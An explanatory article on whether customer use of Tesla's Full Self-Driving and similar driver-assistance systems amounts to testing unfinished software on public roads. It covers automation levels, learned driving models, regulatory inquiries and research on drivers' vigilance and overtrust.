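# Testing unfinished driver-assistance and self-driving features on customers and public roads

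## What driving automation does and who is driving

Several carmakers sell software that steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary streets while the owner sits behind the wheel and watches for mistakes. They release these features before the software can drive safely on its own, then improve it with what they learn on public roads. Tesla has taken this practice furthest with its Full Self-Driving feature, or FSD. Customers first received it in 2020 as a "Beta", the usual term for software that companies release to users knowing it is unfinished. Tesla now sells it as "FSD (Supervised)".

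Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, uses FSD in his 2026 Tesla Model Y. On a trip through San Francisco in 2026, the car drove itself along residential streets, past roadworks on Geary Boulevard and up Twin Peaks, then parked at the Christmas Tree Point lookout, with Hashimi behind the wheel throughout. He estimates he relies on the software about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle.

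Under California's rules, Hashimi was driving, though a passenger would probably say the car was. The state allows driver-assistance systems but holds the motorist responsible, and texting at the wheel remains illegal even while the software controls the vehicle. Engineers reach the same conclusion by breaking driving into its component tasks.

### The driving task and the levels

A driver has to perceive the road, decide what to do, and control the car. Engineers call this the dynamic driving task. One part of it is "object and event detection and response", which means noticing things like a child between parked cars or a light turning red, and reacting to them. Someone who gives up the steering wheel and pedals but keeps this job is still doing part of the driving, and responsibility depends on who does that part.

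SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale that companies and regulators use to describe how driving is divided between the person and the vehicle. The scale, defined in standard J3016, runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
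| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole task in set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, and need not be in the car |
| 5 | Does the same anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

Level 2 is driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. FSD in a customer's car is Level 2.

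The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most here because it shifts responsibility for watching the road from the driver to the system, even though the car may move identically at both levels. Suppose a truck has stopped across the lane, and the software fails to register it and sounds no alarm. At Level 2, the driver has agreed to catch such mistakes and should have been watching and braked. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away and may have been reading. The product has failed, because the system had to either detect the truck or recognize that it was reaching its limits and call the driver back in time.

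A level therefore indicates the role that the manufacturer has assigned to the human, not how well the system drives. Tesla makes this point at length in *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence that supports its request for European approval. The dashboard quotes SAE's J3016, under which a level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and implies no ranking by technical sophistication. Tesla has an interest in that reading, since it wants exemptions from European rules for driver assistance, but the quoted words are SAE's. A company can improve a Level 2 system for years without it becoming Level 3. The system becomes Level 3 when the company tells the human that looking away is fine, even if the system does not yet drive well enough to make that safe.

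Tesla runs a robotaxi service (cars that carry paying passengers under an automated driving system). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the service's Texas and Florida cities as moving to unsupervised operation. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service uses FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver, a trained person who monitors the car for the company, so passengers there ride in a Level 2 car even though the service is called Robotaxi.

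Good performance doesn't change a system's label. Richman (2026) reported in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* that one owner's Model 3 went 20,000 miles without human intervention, which is more than many Americans drive in a year. The owner still had to supervise the car the whole time and would have been responsible for any crash.

Some engineers find the scale too coarse for this. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) use the industry's unofficial term "L2++" for systems that handle most city driving under supervision, and they describe FSD as designed to carry out 100% of the driving task once the driver has picked a destination. That description is wrong under SAE's definitions, because supervision is part of the driving task and the human does it. But it matches how such a trip looks from the driver's seat, so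 a customer could easily conclude that the system is doing all the driving.

### Operating conditions, takeovers and updates

Every automated feature is designed to work on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and light. Engineers call these operating conditions its "operational design domain". Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, keeps its Level 4 cars inside mapped areas. In Austin, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, it began with a bounded service area and widened it as operating data confirmed that the cars could handle local traffic. Tesla's customers can switch on FSD in most places they want to drive, including highways and city streets.

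FSD can go nearly everywhere because a person is there to correct its mistakes, so its wider territory doesn't prove that it is the better driver. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that the unsupervised version Tesla has promised buyers by the summer of 2027 will work only within approved areas and only on its newest hardware.

In a takeover, the human resumes control of the car. A Level 3 system can request one, but at Level 2 the driver often has to take over unprompted, because software that has misclassified a red light as green generates no alarm about the error. FSD does issue warnings, but many of them concern the driver's attention, which is monitored by a cabin camera and sensors in the steering. After prolonged inattention, the car displays "Take Over Immediately" and, if nobody responds, slows to a controlled stop. This protects against a driver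 who has fallen asleep, but it doesn't correct software errors such as the misread light.

Drivers can intervene only if they have time to react. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, opened an inquiry into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, NHTSA holds the driver "fully responsible at all times" but also asks whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene, since some of the reported lane changes came with little notice.

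The system the driver supervises also changes. Manufacturers can send new software to a car remotely, in an over-the-air update, and change the car's driving overnight. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla began sending a release called "v14 lite" to American owners of cars with its older AI3 computer. By Tesla's account, the release changed how those cars handle merges, pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles cutting in. Most of the changes were presumably improvements, but an owner who had learned where the previous version tended to go wrong had to learn again. Owners can also change how the car drives by choosing among the latest version's five driving profiles, which range from "sloth" to "Mad Max". TechSpot notes that the driver remains responsible in all of them.

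### Cameras, lidar and learned driving models

Tesla equips its cars with eight outward-looking cameras. Cameras record only light, so the software must infer distance. Waymo supplements cameras with lidar and radar, which measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which give a coarser picture but get through fog better. The case for combining sensors is that they fail in different conditions, so one may detect a truck that another misses. Cameras, for instance, work poorly in glare and fog, a weakness that US investigators have examined.

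The argument for using only cameras is that humans drive mostly by sight, so a system with cameras and enough training should be able to drive too, and that a cheap car can sell in the millions and collect data everywhere it goes. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo vehicle costs roughly ten times as much as the hardware in a comparable Tesla. This partly explains why Waymo develops its system on its own fleet while Tesla develops FSD on its customers' cars. That division may not last, because the American carmaker Rivian has designed a platform for customer cars with 11 cameras, five radars and a forward-facing laser sensor, and it also plans to learn from what those cars record.

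A second design choice is how the software converts sensor data into driving commands. For about two decades, developers built systems from separate modules that ran in sequence. One module identified objects, the next predicted where they would go, another planned a path and the last turned that path into steering and braking. Some modules used machine learning, but engineers wrote many of the rules by hand and could test each module separately. The main difficulty with this design was the "long tail", the practically endless supply of rare situations for which nobody had written a rule.

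In 2024, with version 12 of FSD, Tesla replaced the chain with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers usually train such an "end-to-end" model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate competent human drivers by predicting from video what they did with the wheel and pedals. It then drives well in common situations but poorly in rare ones, because the recordings contain few examples of rare situations. In the second stage, the developers concentrate on these rare cases, some recorded by the fleet and some simulated, and adjust the model with a scoring system that rewards outcomes such as wide safety margins and smooth braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this stage could eventually produce driving safer than a human's, but they acknowledge that a badly designed score or an unrealistic simulation would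 limit the gains.

Learned models handle many situations that no engineer thought of, and passengers tend to find the ride more natural, but their failures are harder to foresee. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out where it will fail, whereas a network's behavior is spread over a vast number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "stop at red". Retraining the network to fix one fault can also change its behavior in other situations. Tesla has made a similar point to European regulators, arguing that FSD computes its path by continuous probabilistic optimization and so doesn't fit rules written for deterministic systems.

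Several of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's inquiry happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address it. The agency had not established a cause when it opened the case, but it's hard to see how anyone could have identified that intersection by reviewing the software beforehand rather than by driving through it.

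Some developers are trying to regain some predictability. The chip company Nvidia is working with Mercedes-Benz on a design that runs a learned model alongside a conventional rule-based system and hands control to the rule-based system when confidence in the model drops. This should help in unfamiliar situations that lower that confidence, but it will help less when the model is wrong and confidence remains high.

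### The other companies and agencies

Waymo and Tesla are the two main American rivals, but other companies have also put driving automation on public roads. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until a serious crash in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Uber developed its own self-driving cars and tested them with paid safety drivers. In 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In China, carmakers such as Xpeng and Xiaomi sell driver assistance for city streets.

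Besides NHTSA, the United States has the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits that companies need to test or run automated vehicles in the state. In Europe, a government must approve a vehicle or system before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval.

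### How many people use it

Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. It counts people who bought the feature outright as subscribers, but not people on free trials. Stumpf calculates that about half of the total, some 875,000 people, pay $99 a month. Tesla doesn't disclose how long they keep paying. In North America, three out of four new Teslas delivered that quarter came with FSD, up from 55% the quarter before.

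In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that its inquiry covered 2.88 million vehicles, while Tesla counted 1.04 million active FSD subscriptions. The agency included every car that had been equipped with FSD, so lapsed subscriptions and trials probably account for much of the difference.

Europe is still a small market for Tesla's FSD. FSD was available in nine EU countries by the time of the company's third-quarter results, with more than 100,000 users, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

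The distance covered has grown faster than the number of users. Customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, more than 3 billion of them on city streets, according to company figures in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Carscoops reported that the total passed 10 billion in May. By November Tesla claimed more than 27.5 billion kilometers, or about 17 billion miles, in a statement that 新浪汽车 reposted in *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). The statement refers to Tesla's "assisted driving" without naming FSD, so the last figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

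Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles autonomously and Tesla's robotaxis have just passed 10 million, though Tesla didn't make clear whether its total includes supervised trips. Tesla's customers have covered about 85 times Waymo's distance using driver assistance, with a person responsible for watching the road the whole way.

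## What makes customer use a test

Tesla called its first FSD users "beta testers", then dropped "Beta" from the product's name in 2024. What customers had to do didn't change, so the label is a poor guide to whether they are testing the system. It is more useful to compare what they do with the other ways of finding faults in driving software.

### From the test track to the customer's car

On a closed track, the developer decides what happens. Staff can pull a dummy pedestrian across the road a hundred times, and if the car fails to stop, it hits only a dummy. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, advises developers to use track trials and simulation before they take a prototype onto public roads. But a track test covers only the situations somebody thought to stage.

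Road testing with safety drivers adds situations that testers did not stage. In 2021, Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo all said they tested only on private tracks or with trained safety drivers, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*.

Developers can also run a background trial, often called "shadow mode", in which new software runs in a customer's car and computes what it would do but cannot control the car. The developer then compares its choices with what the human or the older software did. This is safe and covers enormous distances, but it doesn't test how the new software handles the results of its own decisions. For example, if the new software would have drifted left, the real car doesn't drift, so the developer can't learn whether the software would have recovered.

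In a beta release, the new software controls the car and the customer corrects it. An ordinary sale followed by updates can look identical to the driver, because in both cases the owner supervises and the software changes overnight.

### Three criteria

A release to customers is a test if the developer knows the feature still fails at things it is meant to do, collects data from users to fix those failures, and relies on users to stop the failures from hurting anyone. All three conditions have to hold, because each is common by itself.

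Basic cruise control relies completely on the driver and will run into the car ahead unless someone brakes. But the manufacturer never offered it as a feature that brakes for traffic and isn't collecting video to teach it to do so, so this is a limit of the product, not an open fault. A background trial has open faults and collects data, but no one has to step in to prevent harm. Waymo may know of faults in its driverless cars and retrain the software to remove them, but it doesn't ask passengers to catch mistakes, so its customers aren't testers, although bystanders still bear some risk from the cars.

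A finished feature that still gets updates is harder to classify. If a carmaker sells a lane-keeping system, learns from complaints that it drifts where the markings are worn, and sends out a fix, it is doing maintenance. But if the company knew about the drift when it sold the system, had the cars send back a clip each time it happened, and counted on drivers to steer back, the same fix would be the result of a test. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart because they differ in what the company knew and planned at release.

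A "beta" label that stays on for years doesn't settle whether customer use is a test either. Tesla used the label for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and in 2016 chief executive Elon Musk said it would remain until the system had covered a billion miles. He also said Autopilot was "not beta software in the standard sense" and that the word was meant to keep drivers from getting comfortable. CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot "Beta" Mean?* (2016) reported these remarks and defended the label as more candid than other carmakers' practice. Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux* said every release went through extensive internal validation before any customer received it.

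Tesla had a reason to play down the word "beta". Germany's vehicle authority had told a newspaper that it would not authorize the function if the word meant incomplete software, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Beta Will Be Complete After, Uh, One Billion Miles*. A company can keep the label on a finished product as a warning or remove it from an unfinished one.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, objects to the phrase "beta test" for a different reason in 4brad's *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test"*. He argues that a proper beta tester tries to break the product and doesn't use it for anything life-critical, whereas every product generates bug reports after release. He is right about bug reports, so collecting data isn't enough to make a release a test. The user's motive seems less important, because someone who only wants to get home can still give the developer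 a record of each mistake and still has to catch it.

### FSD from "Beta" to version 15

In October 2020, Tesla sent FSD Beta to a small group that Musk described as "expert and careful drivers". The software could turn at intersections, change lanes off the highway and steer around other vehicles. Tesla warned drivers on the touchscreen that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, especially at blind corners and intersections. Musk promised a slow, cautious rollout with a wide release by the end of that year, according to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*, but Tesla took two years to release it widely.

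Most of the early users worked for Tesla. A memo from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2021) records a call on March 9, 2021, in which Tesla reported 824 cars in the pilot, 753 of them with employees. Participants had driven a total of about 153,000 miles. Tesla had phoned each participant to explain the feature's limits, but it was about to double the group and was making a video to replace the calls. It planned to take referrals from existing participants and vet the newcomers using insurance data on how they drove. According to the International Business Times, Musk said days later that about 2,000 owners had the software and that Tesla had withdrawn it from some who didn't watch the road.

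Version 9 of the beta followed in 2021, and Musk advised users to "please be paranoid" because there would be unknown issues. In one owner's video, the car scraped a bush and headed straight for a parked car. Jake Fisher, who ran Consumer Reports' auto testing, said customers were "simply paying to be test engineers".

Many owners wanted to join Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta. Some had paid as much as $10,000 for FSD and were demanding access, according to Fortune (2021). That September, Tesla added a button for requesting the beta. It then scored applicants' driving out of 100, based on factors such as hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely, and admitted the highest scorers first. The score mostly measured how people drove by hand, so a high scorer could still be bad at supervising the software.

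In November 2022, Tesla began sending the beta to owners new to the program, and Musk had said that everyone in the United States and Canada would get it by the end of the year, according to Not Tesla App's *Musk Provides Timeline on Full Self-Driving Wide Release*. "Everyone" meant owners who had paid for FSD, and they no longer needed a high score.

Tesla changed the label "Beta" to "Supervised" in the spring of 2024, as version 12 spread through the fleet. The new label describes the customer's job rather than the state of the software.

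Version 13 reached cars with Tesla's newer computer in late 2024. Version 14 followed in October 2025, the first significant update in about a year. Tesla said the gap arose because its team had been working on the robotaxi service in Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025).

Tesla released version 14.3 on April 7, 2026, with a rewrite of the layer that runs the neural network on the car's computer. The rewrite cut reaction time by 20%, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). Version 14.3.2 followed later that month and 14.3.3 in May, and Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) dates 14.3.4 to June 15. A driver who installed all four versions supervised each of them within about ten weeks.

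*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to a first wave of customers on November 21, 2026, and planned a wider release for December. These early-access users get new software before everyone else, much as the beta group did in 2020, though Tesla no longer uses the word "beta".

Tesla's warnings have changed less than its software. In the 2026 notes for "v14 Lite", listed by Teslascope, the company promises that FSD can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and repeats an instruction from 2020: "Do not become complacent."

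### How customers' drives become training data

Tesla's customers produce far more driving video than anyone could watch, and most of it presumably shows routine driving, so Tesla needs a way to find the moments when something went wrong. In the March 2021 call, the company told California officials that it tracked failures and occasions when the feature was switched off, took video of them, then labeled and sorted each event to make improvements. Participants could also send comments by email or letter.

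A takeover is an easy way to flag a clip, but it doesn't show why the driver intervened. The driver may have prevented a crash or decided to stop for lunch. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the reviewer Sawyer Merritt, while trying version 15, wanted a different parking space from the one FSD had picked. He had to take control, select the space and turn FSD back on. In a log that recorded only takeovers, this would look the same as a narrowly avoided collision. Tesla now lets drivers select a reason after they intervene, according to TeslaMagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)* (2026), so the first label can come from the driver.

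Difficult cases from the fleet then go into the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. TeslaMagz credits this stage with better responses to school buses, emergency vehicles and small animals. Some of the data involves no fault, such as the routes that other Teslas take at the start and end of trips, which version 15's navigation learns from. Not all the data comes from customers, since Tesla trained version 15's image-reading component on millions of internet videos.

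Some of the worst mistakes also don't lead to a takeover. If the car rolls through a stop sign and the driver doesn't notice, Tesla needs some other signal to find the clip. The quality of the data therefore depends partly on how closely customers are watching.

### What professional testing requires

Tesla's customers do much the same job as safety drivers, but with far less preparation. AVSC published voluntary guidance on safety drivers in 2019, the year after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

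| | Safety driver under AVSC's guidance | FSD customer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' licensed driving, no recent serious violations, drug and background checks, interviews about attitude | Access to a suitable car with FSD |
| Training | Classroom, closed course, practice with deliberate faults, written and driving tests, then supervised road driving | On-screen warnings and release notes |
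| Time limits | Written limits on hours, with a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline | The driver's own judgment |
| Second person | Recommended in early testing | Not required |
| New software | Briefing on changes and known limitations | Release notes |
| After a mistake | Debriefing with engineers and a written record | Can select a reason on the screen |

Tesla has become much less selective about drivers since it used the driver score. The terms of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14 Trial* cover the car's model, its software version and the country, but include no test of the driver.

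Practice with deliberate faults is probably the most important difference between safety drivers and customers. Trainers put safety drivers in situations the system can't handle, on a closed course or in a simulator, so they have seen it fail before they face a failure in traffic. A customer usually sees the first failure on a public road. The time limits matter less because most private trips are short.

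Good preparation doesn't guarantee good supervision. SAE International's standard for road tests, J3018, covers route selection, driver training and driver monitoring. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, recommends it in Safe Autonomy's *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024). But the standard seems to assume that training works, and Koopman finds it "a bit light" on measuring whether a safety driver reduces the risk.

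Neither document applies to Tesla's customers. AVSC's guidance covers tests of Level 4 and 5 systems, and SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2019) expressly excludes Levels 1 and 2. The guidance therefore covers trained professionals who supervise Level 4 prototypes but not untrained customers who correct similar mistakes in Level 2 cars.

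Software engineers have a broader professional code, from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, that requires "adequate testing, debugging, and review". *Ethical Implications* (Vincent, 2018) applies the code to Autopilot and concludes that Tesla broke it. Vincent reads "adequate" to mean that a company must thoroughly verify software before putting it in cars. On this reading, releasing beta software to drivers breaks the rule, because beta software by definition may not work correctly. App developers routinely release betas, but failures in those apps don't endanger other road users.

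That reading is too strict, because it would condemn any beta, however well tested and closely supervised. Vincent also concedes that no company can test every situation a car will meet. He proposes phased deployment, in which the software works only in conditions where the developer has tested it thoroughly. Musk drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem, saying that Tesla couldn't test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally, "hence public beta". So the dispute is mainly about who should encounter the untested cases first.

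### Tesla's case that FSD is a complete product

Tesla responds that FSD is driver assistance and that supervision is part of how the product works, as with any Level 2 system. It made this case to the California DMV in late 2020, in letters that Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV...* quotes at length. Tesla wrote that even the final release of the city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. In Europe, Tesla also presents FSD (Supervised) as a validated product, with evidence that includes drives on fixed routes in six major cities.

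Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, accepts half of this in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He separates a system's functional level, what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will do eventually. He wrote that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but that Tesla was aiming for a car that drives itself and the beta was a step toward it.

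In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), Koopman and the law professor William Widen concluded that FSD Beta was a Level 4 system under test. Under SAE's standard, design intent sets the level, so a Level 4 prototype should not be called Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman added that if Tesla denied that intent, the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

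Both arguments focus on the automation level because California's permit rules depend on it. But a Level 2 product can also be under test, and the pilot described in Tesla's letters comes close to meeting all three criteria. In the letters, Tesla listed things the software could not recognize or respond to, including construction zones, emergency vehicles and road debris. It described the pilot as still in a "validation and review stage", according to Electrek, and said it was using the pilot's data to refine the feature, according to The Deep Dive. It also made the driver responsible for responding to the system's inappropriate actions.

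Tesla could reply that the items on the list were limits, like those of cruise control, rather than faults it was trying to fix. The December letter supports this, since Tesla said it didn't expect significant improvements in how the feature detected and responded to objects and events. But later releases make the reply much harder to accept, because version 14.3 improved the response to emergency vehicles and Tesla says version 15 is better at spotting debris.

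Tesla's position is stronger today in one respect, because FSD's users are no longer the small, selected group that Smith, Widen and Koopman all pointed to as a sign of a test. Most presumably use it because they want to get somewhere. Yet Tesla's main claim for version 15 is a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical interventions", when a human has to step in. Tesla hasn't published the starting rate, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. But the measure only makes sense if FSD still makes serious mistakes, Tesla counts them and works to reduce them, and a human, the customer in a privately owned Tesla, is there to catch them.

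## Whether a customer can supervise the system

Tesla's warnings to FSD customers are based on the assumption that an attentive driver will catch the software's errors in time. Every carmaker that sells driver assistance assumes this to some extent, but safety depends on it more when the software is unfinished and drives on city streets.

To catch an error, the driver has to notice that the car is doing something unexpected, understand that it is a mistake, decide how to respond, and act. People who drive by hand can skip most of this for their own decisions. For example, someone who has chosen to wait at a red light doesn't need to check whether their foot is staying on the brake.

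### Three seconds at a red light

Suppose a car using driver assistance is waiting at a red light and wrongly sets off, accelerating at 2 m/s². Twelve meters ahead, its path crosses that of the traffic with the green light. No alarm sounds, because the software has misread the light. Once the driver reacts, the car brakes firmly, at 6 m/s².

If the driver brakes *t* seconds after the car starts moving, the car has already covered *t*² meters and is traveling at 2*t* meters per second. Stopping from that speed takes another (2*t*)² ÷ (2 × 6), or *t*²/3 meters, for a total of 4*t*²/3. A driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops after about 5 meters, well short of the conflict point. One who brakes after 3 seconds stops after 12 meters, at the conflict point. If the driver hasn't braked after about 3.5 seconds, the car reaches that point at 25 km/h (about 15 mph).

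Three seconds is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the light. A driver who has glanced elsewhere will feel the car move and probably assume the light has turned green, since that is usually why cars pull away at intersections. To stop the car, that driver must look up, find the light, see that it is red, rule out a green arrow and move a foot to the brake.

The driver's foot may also be over the wrong pedal. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analyzed 99 interviews with Tesla owners. One owner almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking and said this made them feel "very safe". This sensibly guards against an error the driver has met before, but the driver will take longer to brake if the car sets off by itself.

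Most research on reaction times concerns Level 3 systems, which prompt the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They measure reaction time from the system's prompt to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. An analysis of 520 cases from the literature gives an average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are skewed, so a fair number of drivers need much longer than average.

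In the red-light example, a driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds stops about 2 meters short of the conflict point. In a simulator experiment with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, which would put the car a meter past that point. Both times are measured from a request to take over, but the driver at the red light gets no request. If the first driver needs one more second to notice that something is wrong, the car reaches the cross traffic before the driver touches the brake.

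However, participants in Level 3 studies could often watch videos or do other tasks before the request, so a Level 2 driver who is really watching should respond faster. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, though many of those drivers were presumably professionals who expected trouble. With that response time, the car in the example stops within 2 meters. An alert driver can therefore catch this error easily, but it is uncertain how long a customer stays alert.

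### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automation, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. They also leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

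Bainbridge drew on "vigilance" experiments, in which people watch for rare signals. Even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Operators also lose manual skills they stop using, and they lose their feel for the current state of the process. Plant operators who ran the process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

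More happens on a road than on a control panel, so the half-hour figure probably doesn't carry over directly. It should fit an empty highway better than a city street. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla owners between February and June 2022, and 47 said Autopilot made them more aware of the car and its surroundings. That is plausible, since a driver who doesn't have to hold the lane can look further down the road. But the interviews also include accounts of drivers who let their minds wander, hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the car, or slept.

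Complacency, in this research, means failing to monitor a system because it usually works. Drivers can be complacent even while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments at Volvo in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

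Those drivers had the obstacle in view but didn't realize they needed to act, because they expected the car to handle it. They may have felt safer on a test track than they would have in traffic, which would make the 28% too high for real roads. But they had only 30 minutes to build up trust in the car, while many FSD customers have had years.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to study drivers on public roads. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) covers two of these studies. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the car's Pilot Assist system on than when driving without it.

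The researchers split the volunteers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third didn't, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. Drivers may have switched it on for easy stretches, where they would have been more willing to eat anyway, so Pilot Assist may not have caused all the difference. The study also doesn't show how many extra crashes such distraction would cause.

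### Why better software can make failures harder to catch

Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex systems, calls the central difficulty the "automation conundrum". The more reliable the automation, the less likely the person overseeing it is to know what is going on and be able to take over. Boredom, complacency and excessive trust all increase as the automation improves. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) presents her argument, which draws on four decades of research.

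Interviews with Tesla owners fit this pattern. In 2022, when FSD Beta made frequent mistakes, 25 of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said it increased their workload and 19 said it increased their stress. With Autopilot, a more mature system mostly for highways, 73 people reported a lower workload and 22 described relying on it too much.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) used the same interviews to examine why people took over. One owner doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without a takeover. Others took over before a turn rather than risk the car not making it. Several switched the beta off when they were tired because they found supervising it harder work than driving.

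Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) heard quite different accounts two years later, when they interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024 for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. Fifteen of the 17 used the software at least 90% of the time. One had driven perhaps a mile by hand on a 600-mile trip. Another said it was possible to zone out and not remember driving, and a third had briefly fallen asleep on the highway. By 2024, some owners might have turned the software on because they were tired, which in 2022 would have been a reason to turn it off.

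The two research teams interviewed different people, and both recruited largely through online communities of Tesla enthusiasts, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest that attention fades as the software improves because drivers see fewer mistakes to remind them to watch. Some of the 2024 drivers said they became more alert after the car did something unexpected, and one described an intersection where FSD behaved the same way about 98 times in 100, then did something else.

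Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She recommended practice in a simulator instead. She thought the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Tesla has instead reduced the instruction it gives FSD drivers, from phone calls with each participant to on-screen warnings.

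The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize. Early FSD Beta jerked the wheel and wobbled at junctions, so even an inattentive driver could tell something was wrong. A smoother system can make a mistake without such warning signs. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides it until the operator can no longer recover. NASA slides on automation failures include a China Airlines jet that rolled over in flight after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust.

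Nebot and Berrio Perez count FSD's natural motion and its display of the car's planned path as strengths, because both reduce the driver's anxiety and increase trust during supervision. The display could help a driver catch an error early if it shows a path through a red light before the car moves and the driver is looking at the screen. But more trust is an improvement only if drivers trusted the system too little before, and many seem to rely on it more than its performance justifies, which is called overtrust.

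*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. In the survey, 53% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Product names, advertising, the owners' ages and Super Cruise's hands-free design may account for some of that gap.

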